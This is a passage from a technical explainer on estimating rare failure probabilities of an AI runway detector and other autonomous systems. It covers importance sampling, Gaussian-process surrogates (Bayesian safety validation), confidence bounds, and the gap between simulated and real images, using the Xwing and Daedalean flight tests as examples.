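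Adding distributions does not always help, though. Gao and Karniadakis compared the improved cross-entropy method with their own version, Safe-ICE, using 1,000 samples per stage and 50 runs for each problem. In the rarest case of each problem, they found:

| Problem | Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three failure regions | Improved cross-entropy, 3 components | 24% | 7% |
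| Three failure regions | Improved cross-entropy, 6 components | 31% | 32% |
| Three failure regions | Safe-ICE | 8% | 15% |
| Four failure regions | Improved cross-entropy, 2 components | 4% | 12% |
| Four failure regions | Improved cross-entropy, 4 components | 58% | 100% |
| Four failure regions | Safe-ICE | 1.5% | 9% |

The first row is the most worrying for a safety test. The runs agree closely because they tend to miss the same region. Safe-ICE starts with a broad distribution that often produces extreme conditions, then narrows it as the search proceeds. It also removes unneeded components.

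### Guarding against missed regions

One remedy is to draw a share $\lambda$ of the approaches from the operational model and the rest from the search's proposal. The combined proposal is then at least $\lambda\, p(x)$ everywhere, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. In the example, drawing half of the approaches from the operational model reduces the largest weight from 140 to about 2. But 49% of runs with 10,000 approaches still miss region B, and 86% miss it when the share is one tenth. Mixing finds unknown failures no faster than plain sampling would with only the share $\lambda$ of the approaches. With a share of one half, the tester needs about 42,500 approaches for a 95% chance of sampling B at least once.

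Extreme weights can also occur near failures that the search has found, if the proposal is too narrow. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, illustrate this with a standard normal variable that causes a failure when it exceeds 4. The cross-entropy fit is a normal distribution with mean 4.23 and variance 0.047, so a failure at 5.5 has about 67,000 times the weight of one at 4.2. They prove that, when the operational model is normal, the estimate has a finite variance if every component of the proposal has more than half the operational model's variance in every direction.

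The test problem for the variance limit had two failure regions and a failure probability of $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Plain sampling found no failures in 16 of 20 runs of 100,000 samples each. With the same number of samples for the final estimate, a proposal that mixed in 10% of the operational model gave estimates with a spread of 7.5%. A similar proposal with the variance limit gave estimates with a spread of 1.8%, and adding a staged search at the start reduced the spread to 0.7%.

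Lorek and colleagues warn that a finite variance can still be too large to be useful and that their search may miss regions. Another of their tests shows why close agreement between runs is not enough to establish that an estimate is accurate. They added random disturbances to the weights of an image-recognition network and estimated how often its error exceeded a limit. Their estimates varied by less than 1% between runs but differed by about 5% from a reference based on 50 million plain samples. The reference's standard error is only about 2%, so sampling error in the reference probably does not explain the whole difference.

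Kinnear and DiazDelaO try to find more regions by running many short searches and keeping each one away from areas that earlier searches explored. They treat two points as belonging to separate areas if the point halfway between them scores better than both. This test needs a graded score, and checking a single midpoint can give the wrong answer when the boundary between passing and failing is irregular.

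Arief and colleagues avoid underestimation by calculating an upper limit on the failure probability. They train a classifier to recognise failures, then adjust it to label a condition safe only if the system has passed a test at least as extreme in every respect. All other conditions count as failures, so untested regions raise the estimate.

The method assumes that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible for haze density, but it would not hold for the detector in the earlier example, which misses the runway only between 3.45 and 3.55 nautical miles. After a successful test at 3.6 nautical miles, the method would label that band safe.

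A tester also needs a confidence bound that is valid for the actual number of samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that rare-event methods usually provide an estimate or an interval that is accurate only for very large samples, and that neither amounts to a guarantee. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound for importance sampling that holds for any sample size. If the operational model supplies a share $\lambda$ of the proposal, then with confidence $1 - \beta$,

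$$p_{\text{fail}} \le \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)\lambda}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the sample happened to miss. In the example of regions A and B, with 10,000 approaches, half of them from the operational model, the 95% bound is about $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ when the sample misses B. This is 18 times the budget, so the detector does not pass.

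This protection requires a large sample. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the last term alone exceeds the budget of $10^{-4}$ until the tester has drawn about 172,000 approaches. Even with $\lambda = 1$, which is plain sampling, the tester must draw 86,000, nearly three times as many as the zero-failure test requires. The bound is more useful for a detector that barely meets its budget. If the true failure probability is 90% of the budget and half of the proposal covers the failures perfectly, about 1.8 million approaches are enough. Plain sampling with the exact binomial bound would take about 10 million for a 95% chance of passing.

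Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated four-rotor drone that failed on about 1.37% of flights. With a million samples and 99.9999% confidence, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, tighter than the 1.43% from plain sampling. However, the drone's failure rate is more than 100 times the failure probability allowed for the runway detector, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for much rarer failures.

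### Searching without estimating

Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks in safety testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur. A few failures can teach a developer a lot about how to improve a detector, even if their probability is unknown. But a search that is very good at finding failures may tell the developer almost nothing about how often they occur.

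Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for collisions in commercial software for self-driving trucks. In their simulations, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and errors in the truck's perception make that vehicle appear in the wrong place. They generated these errors in three ways:

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
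|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing, which learns by trial and error which perception errors cause collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the runs with random errors can be used to estimate how often the truck would collide. The 2,000 runs without a collision give a 95% upper bound of 0.15% per run. This bound applies only to the assumed perception errors, which Warner and colleagues based on a limit for acceptable sensors, not on measurements. Neither search estimates the collision frequency, and the 94.6% is the success rate of a program trained to cause collisions.

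Adaptive stress testing caused more collisions than diffusion-based sampling, but they tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied collisions, from perception errors that were more likely to occur. Its collisions would be more useful for building a proposal, because a proposal has to cover every important kind of failure.

A tester can use failures from several searches to design a proposal distribution, mix in a share of the operational model, and then draw a fresh sample to estimate the failure probability. As with a zero-failure test, the tester should fix the plan, including the proposal and the sample size, before drawing this sample. If each test returns only a pass or a fail, a surrogate model can provide graded predictions to guide the search.

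## A surrogate-based estimate for a real detector

Moss and colleagues published a method of this kind in May 2023 and revised it in June 2024. Their method, Bayesian safety validation (BSV), fits a surrogate to the results of a few tests and uses it to choose the next ones. It then estimates the failure probability from the surrogate's predictions rather than from a count of failed tests. Using 999 simulated images, they estimated that Xwing's runway detector misses the runway in 5.8 images per 1,000.

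A detector that fails this often is easy to reject. Whether the same method could justify accepting a much better detector depends on how the surrogate predicts performance between the tested conditions.

### A map drawn from passes and failures

BSV's surrogate is a Gaussian process, a standard tool for fitting a surface through scattered measurements. It predicts a value at every point, with a standard deviation that is small near tested points and grows farther away. In the runway case, each point consists of a glide angle between 1° and 7° and a distance between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles.

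A Gaussian process predicts values of any size, but each test returns only 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. Moss and colleagues therefore move these results slightly inwards, to $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and convert each adjusted result $\phi$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}$$

where $s$ is a constant. This makes passes negative and failures positive. They fit the Gaussian process to the $z$ values, then reverse the conversion to get a predicted failure probability $\hat{f}(x)$ between 0 and 1. The surrogate classifies a point as a failure if $\hat{f}(x)$ is at least one half.

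The kernel, a formula for how similar two results should be, determines how far each test influences the map:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|}{\ell}\right)$$

Moss and colleagues set $\ell$ to about 0.9, so the correlation between two points falls to 0.37 when they are 0.9 units apart. Far from all tests, the surrogate has no information and its prediction returns to one half. But even a faint influence from the nearest tests moves the prediction above or below one half. With one input and this kernel, the prediction between two neighbouring passes stays below one half however far apart they are, so a failure region that fits between them does not appear on the map.

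### Three rules for choosing tests

Each iteration of BSV adds three tests, one from each of these rules:

1. Uncertainty exploration picks the point with the largest value of $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the surrogate's standard deviation, $p$ is the operational model, $t$ is the number of the iteration and $\alpha$ is a constant.
2. Boundary refinement picks the point with the largest value of $\left(\hat{f}(x)(1-\hat{f}(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\right)p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$. The product $\hat{f}(1-\hat{f})$ is largest where $\hat{f}$ is one half, which is the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
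3. Failure region sampling draws a random point from the operational model, restricted to the places where $\hat{f}(x) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)$ is at least one half.

The exponent $1/\alpha t$ gradually reduces the influence of the operational model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and one condition is a million times rarer than another, the rarer one gets a millionth of the other's weight in the first iteration, a quarter in the tenth and 87% in the hundredth. The search therefore starts with common conditions and later spreads over the whole domain.

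With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation of a Gaussian process depends only on where the tests are, not on their results. Uncertainty exploration therefore fills the largest gaps and cannot favour those more likely to contain a failure.

After the last iteration, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the domain. With $\hat{g}(x)$ equal to 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is

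$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{250{,}000} p(x_i)\,\hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{250{,}000} p(x_i)}$$

Because the grid points are fixed, this amounts to adding up the operational probability of the predicted failure regions, although they describe it as a special case of importance sampling. The detector itself does not run on any of the 250,000 points.

### Problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues first tried BSV on three artificial problems with two inputs each. "Representative" has one failure region, shaped like the runway detector's. "Squares" has two separate square regions, and "Mixture" has three rounded ones. They compared BSV with plain sampling and with population Monte Carlo, which adapts its proposal distribution in rounds. Those two methods had 252,500 samples per run, but plain sampling found no failures in Representative. BSV's estimates settled within 1,000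 tests on all three problems, and after about 100 on Representative and Squares.

In a second comparison, they kept the Gaussian process but chose its 999 tests in other ways. The estimates had the following relative errors:

| Choice of tests | Representative | Squares | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube (random, but evenly spread along each input) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence (a fixed, evenly spread pattern) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
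| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Uniformly random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| BSV's three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The regular grid's surrogate classified 99.3% of the Representative domain correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 58%. The misclassified 0.7% included the regions that most affected this probability under the operational model. A surrogate's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its failure probability estimate.

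Moss and colleagues also tested each rule separately and in combination on Squares, with 90 tests per run and five runs for each combination:

| Rules | Share of tests that failed | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
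| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone tends to trace the edge of one square and miss the other. Most of the accuracy in this experiment came from exploration, which samples where the surrogate is uncertain. Exploration alone did almost as well as all three rules together, and with only five runs the difference could be chance. The other two rules found many more failures, which is useful to a developer who wants to improve the detector.

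### The runway detector

For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues generated images with the flight simulator X-Plane. They used the operational model described earlier, which favours glide angles near 3° and short distances. After 333 iterations, the detector had failed 571 of 999 tests, and the map showed several separate failure regions. The estimate settled after a little over 400 tests.

BSV concentrated on difficult conditions and found 571 failures in 999 images. Plain sampling from the operational model would have found only about six, but that would have been plenty to reject the detector. The chance of two or more failures in 999 images is only 0.5% if the failure probability is one in 10,000, but 98% if it is 5.8 in 1,000. Plain sampling could also have estimated the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% from about 17,000 images. The experiment therefore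 did not yet test BSV on rare failures.

Nobody can calculate the estimate's error because the detector's true failure probability is unknown. The settled estimate shows only that further tests, chosen with the help of the same surrogate, had stopped changing the map much.

Moss and colleagues also report an input coverage of 0.681. They take a grid of points a distance $\delta$ apart, measure the distance from each point to the nearest test, and cap it at $\delta$. Coverage is 1 minus the average of these distances divided by $\delta$, so 0.681 means that the average distance is about a third of the grid spacing, not that they tested 68% of the domain. Coverage was a poor guide to accuracy on the artificial problems. On Representative, the regular grid had the highest coverage, 0.774, and the largest error, while BSV had the lowest coverage, 0.638, and the smallest error.

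### Could the method support one in 10,000?

The grid divides 6° of glide angle and 3.9 nautical miles of distance into 500 steps each, so one cell covers about 0.012° by 14.5 metres. Near the peak of the operational model, at a glide angle of 3° and the shortest distance, one cell has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. An unseen failure region of two such cells would exceed a budget of $10^{-4}$. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers the length of two cells in just over half a second.

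BSV would be unlikely to find a region this small. If its 999 tests were spread evenly over the domain, they would have a 0.8% chance of hitting a given pair of cells. Plain sampling would have an 11% chance of hitting this pair, because it draws more often from the peak. A finer grid would not help, since it would only evaluate the same surrogate at more points.

The number of tests is a tighter limit than the grid. In the runway case, 428 tests passed, and the surrogate predicted success for 99.4% of the operational model. Each pass therefore represents, on average, 0.23% of all images, which is 23 times the budget. To accept a detector on this evidence, an assessor has to believe that images close to a passing one would also pass.

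That belief is reasonable for some failures, such as those that occur because the runway looks too small. A runway looks smaller from farther away, so the boundary between success and failure should be fairly smooth. The belief is not reasonable for failures that appear and disappear between nearly identical images. These cannot be predicted from a record of passes and failures, because the record does not show how narrowly the detector passed.

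The estimate for a deterministic system like the detector also has no confidence interval. It uses only the surrogate's prediction at each grid point and ignores the standard deviation. Moss and colleagues could have drawn many possible maps from the Gaussian process and calculated a failure probability for each, but the spread of these values would depend on the kernel they chose. The bound that Dietrich and colleagues derived for importance sampling does not apply, because it requires tests drawn at random from a known distribution and two of BSV's three rules pick the point with the highest score.

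### More than two conditions

Real approaches vary in more than glide angle and distance. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different runways, but acknowledge that their grid may not scale to more dimensions. With 500 steps per input, three inputs need 125 million grid points and six need about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$. Random draws from the operational model could replace the grid, because the surrogate takes little enough compute to run a million times or more.

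The gaps between tests are harder to deal with. In two dimensions, 999 evenly spread tests cover about 32 values of each input. In six dimensions, they cover about three, and covering 32 would take about a billion tests. Fitting an ordinary Gaussian process also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take about 1,000 times as long to fit.

In a 2023 talk, Durand said tests on a regular grid have the same problem, because samples move apart as dimensions are added and a failure is very likely to go undiscovered between two of them. Durand presented BSV as a more efficient alternative, but said the team was still working on its reliability between samples and on extending it to many dimensions.

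Some conditions also have no natural measure of distance. A sun elevation of 11° is close to one of 10°, but it is unclear how similar one airport's runway is to another's. A tester could fit a separate surrogate for each runway, but this multiplies the number of tests. The tester could instead describe runways by features such as width, surface and surroundings, but the surrogate would miss any failure that depends on a feature not included.

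### Correcting the surrogate with more tests

Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, point out that a failure probability estimated only from a surrogate inherits the surrogate's bias. They also found that tests aimed at the failure boundary soon stop being useful. On one function with two inputs, the estimate was as good after 100 tests as after 150.

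Their remedy is to stop early and spend the remaining tests on checking doubtful predictions. For a runway detector, this would work as follows:

1. Draw a million images' worth of conditions from the operational model and let the surrogate classify them all.
2. Find the conditions where the predicted failure probability is closest to one half.
3. Render those images, run the detector on them, and replace the predictions with the actual results.

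Booth and Renganathan tried this on four functions with two to six inputs and failure probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$. Using 150 to 600 tests per function, they got better estimates than with the alternatives they compared. Surrogates can therefore handle probabilities close to the detector's budget, at least for functions like these. But each of their tests returned a number, which meant failure if it crossed a threshold. Unlike a bare pass, a result just below the threshold shows that a failure may be near. A tester could give a surrogate similar information about a runway detector by using a graded score such as confidence.

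Checking doubtful predictions corrects errors near a known boundary. It cannot be relied on to correct a failure region that the surrogate confidently classifies as safe. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that a region missed at the start may stay undetected however long the search runs. They therefore draw some tests from the operational model throughout, and split the failure probability into two parts:

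$$p_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\hat{g}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x) - \hat{g}(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over the operational model. The tester can calculate the first average from millions of surrogate predictions, which take little compute. The second is the surrogate's average error, which the tester estimates by weighting the results of actual tests. On a function with a failure probability of $9.1 \times 10^{-5}$, the combined estimate settled after about 200 tests. In an example with four failure regions, the five initial tests missed three of them, but the search had found all four after 45 tests.

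Their proof that the method will eventually find every failure region assumes an unlimited number of tests. With a limited number, the correction works only if some tests land in the region the surrogate missed. A tester who assumes nothing about the shape of the failure regions may want to show with 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the images the surrogate classifies as safe. That takes as many failure-free images as the zero-failure test needs without a surrogate.

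### Testing whole runs

The runway experiment tested single images, but the budget applies to approaches. A tester could apply BSV to approaches if each test were a complete simulated descent. Distance would no longer be an input, because every descent passes through all distances. But turbulence and other random disturbances could make two descents in the same conditions end differently, so the system would no longer be deterministic.

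BSV has a version for such systems. It draws tests at random from the scoring rules and weights their actual results:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $w_i$ is the importance weight. Moss and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that estimates its position from noisy measurements. In the rarer of two failure cases, 100,000 plain runs produced about 41 failures, a probability of $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$. About 9% of BSV's runs failed, and its estimate became stable with fewer runs. This failure probability is closer to the detector's budget than the one in the runway experiment, but the problem had only one input.

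This version also provides a confidence interval, based on the variance

$$\sum_i \bar{w}_i^2\,(y_i - \hat{p}_{\text{fail}})^2$$

where the weights $\bar{w}_i$ add up to 1. If no test fails, every $y_i$ and the estimate are 0, so the interval is zero plus or minus zero. A very good detector would therefore appear to have a failure probability of exactly zero after any number of tests. The zero-failure bound avoids this mistake, since it still allows for a failure probability of 3% after 100 successful approaches.

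A NASA tool called SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) already tests complete runs. He, Yu and colleagues used it in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* to test a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline. Each run in X-Plane lasted 1,500 images, and the outcome measured was the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline. This measure counts a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway as a failure, but not small errors that the controller corrects.

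SYSAI also chooses tests near a predicted safety boundary, but its surrogate uses "dynamic trees", which divide the domain into regions, fit a simple model in each, and revise the divisions as results arrive. SYSAI then describes the boundaries with geometric shapes that an engineer can read. Durand and colleagues object that it needs these shapes to be specified as formulas and that it is tailored to sequential data. That tailoring is an advantage here, because an approach is a sequence.

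The experiments revealed problems that a test of only glide angle and distance could not show. The taxiing network, trained on images from 9 a.m., did well between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., but its success rate fell sharply after that, when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. In another experiment, He and colleagues covered part of the image with a black square to imitate dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most places, but even a small one greatly reduced performance when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

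*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compares two networks for the same task. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors, so judging them by single-image errors alone would have been misleading.

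Each taxi run takes about three minutes because the simulation works in real time, so 999 runs would take one computer about two days. In these studies, SYSAI produced maps of safe conditions and success rates for particular conditions. A tester would still have to combine such results with an operational model to get a failure probability for a budget.

### A certification argument built on the estimate

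Durand and colleagues proposed a certification argument for Xwing's detector that centres on using BSV to estimate the failure probability of the final network in the form that will run on the aircraft. They obtained $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, which is 58 times the budget of $10^{-4}$ per approach, even before allowing for the difference between an image and an approach.

The two papers give the same figure, but this should not be taken as a successful replication because their calculations were very different. Moss and colleagues ran 333 iterations. Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped after 33 iterations (99 tests) to have an example of a detector that misses its target. They also used a narrower distribution of glide angles and a wider one of distances, and the distance model alone can change a failure probability more than tenfold.

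Durand and colleagues propose three responses to the high estimate: restrict the detector to conditions where it works well, improve the network, or fly some of the test points.

Their suggested restriction to within 2 nautical miles of the runway removes about 18% of images under their distance model. The remaining images would meet the budget only if about 98.6% of the estimated failure probability came from beyond 2 nautical miles. The surrogate's map may show this, but 99 tests are far too few to confirm it. Even if all 99 had been random images from within the limit and had passed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 3%, or 300 times the budget.

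Choosing the limit from the same tests can also make a detector look more reliable than it is. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of images at every distance, so a distance limit does not reduce its failure rate. In 99 random tests, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If the developer then sets the limit just short of the nearest failure, the remaining tests will contain no failures, although the detector still fails on 1% of images within the limit.

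The example in Durand's talk had a failure probability of about 5%, and its most likely failure was at 3 nautical miles. The proposed limit was 3 nautical miles instead of 2. A limit changed to fit the observed failures needs a new test. The developer can use BSV's map to choose the limit, but should then fix it and draw fresh approaches from the restricted operational model. A physical reason for the limit, such as the number of pixels the runway occupies at that distance, would also strengthen the case.

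Retraining the network also requires a new search. The developer could run the new network on the 999 existing images with little effort, but BSV selected many of them to trace the old network's failure boundary.

The third response is to fly some of the test points in a real aircraft and compare the results with the simulator's. Moss and colleagues recommend a representative subset that leaves out positions too dangerous to fly. This would take fewer flights than there are points, because one approach at a steady 3° passes through every distance and so checks a whole row of the map.

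*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) offers one way to choose the flights. It pairs a cheap system with an expensive one and uses results from both to pick the next test of the expensive one. Its selection rule balances conditions likely to cause a failure against conditions unlike those already tested. With the simulator as the cheap system and the aircraft as the expensive one, a developer could look for varied failures within a fixed number of flights. The failures found this way would not give a failure probability, because the rule is designed to favour them.

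Both Xwing papers reported that the work was supporting an FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Joby Aviation has since bought Xwing's autonomous flight business. According to Flying's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing*, the system had by then made more than 250 autonomous flights and 500 automatic landings. Even if the runway detector had never failed in 500 independent approaches, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.6%, or 60 times the budget.

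The aircraft has also operated beyond the familiar runways on which Xwing trained its detector. It took part in a military exercise in Hawaii in July 2025, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes it as able to land at unfamiliar airfields using onboard sensors and imagery. Santa Cruz Works' *Joby Aviation Kicks Off Texas Flight Campaign* reports that a pilot on the ground still commanded its flights in 2026.

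## From simulated images to real approaches

Moss and colleagues ran Xwing's detector on images from X-Plane, so their estimate of 5.8 missed runways per 1,000 images applies to X-Plane's runways. A camera on an aircraft records different images of the same places, and the detector may do better or worse on them, a difference called the simulation gap.

Running more simulated approaches does not narrow it. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the per-approach failure probability in the simulator, $p_{\text{real}}$ the one in real flight, and $\hat{p}$ the estimate from $n$ simulated approaches. Then

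$$|\hat{p} - p_{\text{real}}| \le |\hat{p} - p_{\text{sim}}| + |p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}|$$

The sampling error, $|\hat{p} - p_{\text{sim}}|$, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gap, $|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}|$, does not depend on $n$ at all.

Suppose a detector fails on 2 in 100,000 simulated approaches but on 30 in 100,000 real ones, three times a budget of 10 in 100,000. A million simulated approaches would produce about 20 failures and a 95% upper bound of 2.9 in 100,000. Ten million would lower the bound to about 2.2 in 100,000. Both bounds are below the budget, so the tester would pass the detector in either case. The larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the simulated failure rate, which is a poor guide to the real one.

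### Where the gap comes from

Simulated and real images of a runway can differ in several ways:

- Texture: Bing Maps and ArcGIS lay satellite photographs flat over the terrain, while flight simulators build runways from 3D models with their own surfaces. A network can learn to recognise those surfaces instead of runways in general.
- Lighting: a satellite photograph contains the shadows of the moment when the satellite took it, whatever time of day the tester wants to simulate. At night, lamps outline the runway and its colour and surface almost disappear.
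- Lens and sensor: Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its evening images were darker than the scene looked to the pilots. A simulator that renders what a person would see makes dusk too easy.
- Runway wear: real runways have tyre marks, patches and faded paint, which a 3D model may leave out.
- Misplaced scenery and labels: a simulated runway may be a few metres from its true position, and the box that marks the "correct" answer in a real image may be wrong too.

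Label errors can make a good detector look bad. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real images that a program had labelled from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. They warn that poor calibration or a cloud in front of the runway can make such labels wrong. If a distant runway is 10 pixels tall and its label is placed 2 pixels too high, a perfect detection has an intersection over union of only 0.67 with the label.

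Some errors stay hidden in simulation because the simulator and the landing system share them. On one of Daedalean's flights, the system misjudged its position because its database had the wrong runway width. A simulator that took its runways from the same database would have drawn that runway at the same wrong width, so the system would have calculated its position correctly.

### Transfer between simulators

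LARD 2.0 tested how much the source of the images matters. Its generator can render the same scene description with five sources: ArcGIS, Bing Maps, Google Earth Studio, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The study trained eleven detectors with the same design (YOLOv11, a standard object detector) and settings: five on one source each, five on four sources each, and one on all five. It then tested every detector on images from each source.

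Their measure was average precision, which combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of runways that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. For the overall comparison, a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5.

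| Training images | Performance |
|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane, poor on the other four sources, and clearly weak overall |
| ArcGIS only, or Bing Maps only | Reasonably good on each other's images, less so on Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio |
| Google Earth Studio only | Best overall of the single-source detectors |
| All sources but one | Between the single-source detectors and the one trained on all five, and closer to the latter |
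| All five | Best overall |

Google Earth Studio combines satellite photographs with 3D buildings, so it shares features with both the flat maps and the flight simulators. This probably explains why training on it transferred best. More varied training data usually helped, but on Flight Simulator images, the detector trained without Google Earth Studio beat the one trained on all the sources.

The detectors trained on four sources are the most informative about real flight, because each was also tested on images from the fifth source, which it had never seen. They lost some performance on those images, but much less than the detector trained only on X-Plane. Real images could still be harder than those from any of the five sources, which all lack a real camera's defects. Two of the sources are also so similar that they hardly count as separate tests.

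The experiment measures transfer between simulators, and its scores are not failure rates on real approaches. Average precision can't be converted into a failure rate even for the simulated images. Many studies average it over ten overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. By that measure, a detector that finds every runway with an overlap of 0.72 scores 0.5, because it passes five of the ten cut-offs. A detector that misses half the runways and boxes the others perfectly also scores about 0.5.

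The score also depends on which runways count as correct. Another experiment in LARD 2.0 used a detector trained to find runways both inside the operational domain and just outside it. The same boxes scored 0.87 when only runways inside the domain counted as correct and 0.97 when both kinds did.

A tester could still use the five sources to look for problems with little effort. If the detector passes an approach rendered with Google Earth Studio and fails the same approach in Flight Simulator, at least one of the two results must be wrong for the real approach. Agreement between the results is weaker evidence, because both renderings could leave out the same feature of the real approach.

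### Tests on real images

Chigot and colleagues used real images from an aircraft that Airbus had equipped with cameras. They trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, on 10,000 images from X-Plane 12 showing 199 airports, or on both. They tested them on 200 real images by day and 200 by night, all from eight airports that were not in the training data. These are the average precisions over the ten overlap cut-offs:

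| Training images | Real images, day | Real images, night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| X-Plane, day | 0.590 | Not reported |
| X-Plane, half day and half night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Real and X-Plane, day | 0.653 | Not reported |
| Real (day) and X-Plane (half day, half night) | 0.668 | 0.434 |

By day, the detector trained only on X-Plane did as well on real images as the one trained on real images. This seems to conflict with the LARD 2.0 result, but the two studies used different detectors and test images. Chigot and colleagues also gave the X-Plane detector ten times as many images and airports, and started every detector from a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Poor transfer from one simulator to others therefore does not imply equally poor transfer to real images. At night, simulated training images helped a lot, but every detector still did much worse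 than by day.

Both experiments were about training. For a safety test, we need to know whether a finished detector behaves the same way on simulated and real images of the same approach. Good performance on real images after training on simulated ones does not establish this.

The LARD dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough comparison because it contains both synthetic images and hand-labelled real frames from YouTube landing videos. One detector designed for runways had an average precision of 0.760 on LARD's synthetic test images, 0.611 on its ordinary real images and 0.413 on its difficult real images. This large drop does not isolate the simulation gap, because the real images also show different runways from different positions. Matching simulated views would be hard to render because the videos come without the aircraft's position or a description of the camera.

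Statistical guarantees obtained on simulated images do not carry over to real ones either. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge each predicted box by a margin so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability. The method calculates the margin from the detector's errors on a set of calibration images. It assumes that the calibration images and later images are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Simulated images followed by real ones are not exchangeable, so boxes enlarged to contain 95% of simulated runways may contain a much smaller share of real ones.

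### Eighteen approaches in Florida

Daedalean and the FAA ran the flight tests in March 2021. Daedalean mounted a 12-megapixel camera under the wing of a Cessna 182, and FAA staff watched the system's output from the cabin. Over two flights, the pilot made eighteen approaches, some of them deliberately steep or with sharp turns.

| Light | Runway | Approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10, with 25 approaches in the training data | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief losses in sharp turns |
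| Midday | Vero Beach 12L, not in the training data | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the two where a parallel runway came into view first |
| Evening, sun in view | Vero Beach 12R, not in the training data | 3 | Guidance on all, with a small position error from the wrong runway width |
| Evening to dusk | Sebastian 23, with two approaches in the training data | 7 | Guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |

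Each flight also ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida. The system gave good guidance on the first landing, a steep 8° approach, but gave none on the second, when the light was too poor for its operating limits.

If the two approaches without guidance count as failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 31%. Even with no failures, eighteen approaches would have given a bound of 15%. Both figures treat the approaches as independent, although they took place on two flights and at only four runways. The flights also used an unfinished version of the system, which had no working check for unfamiliar images.

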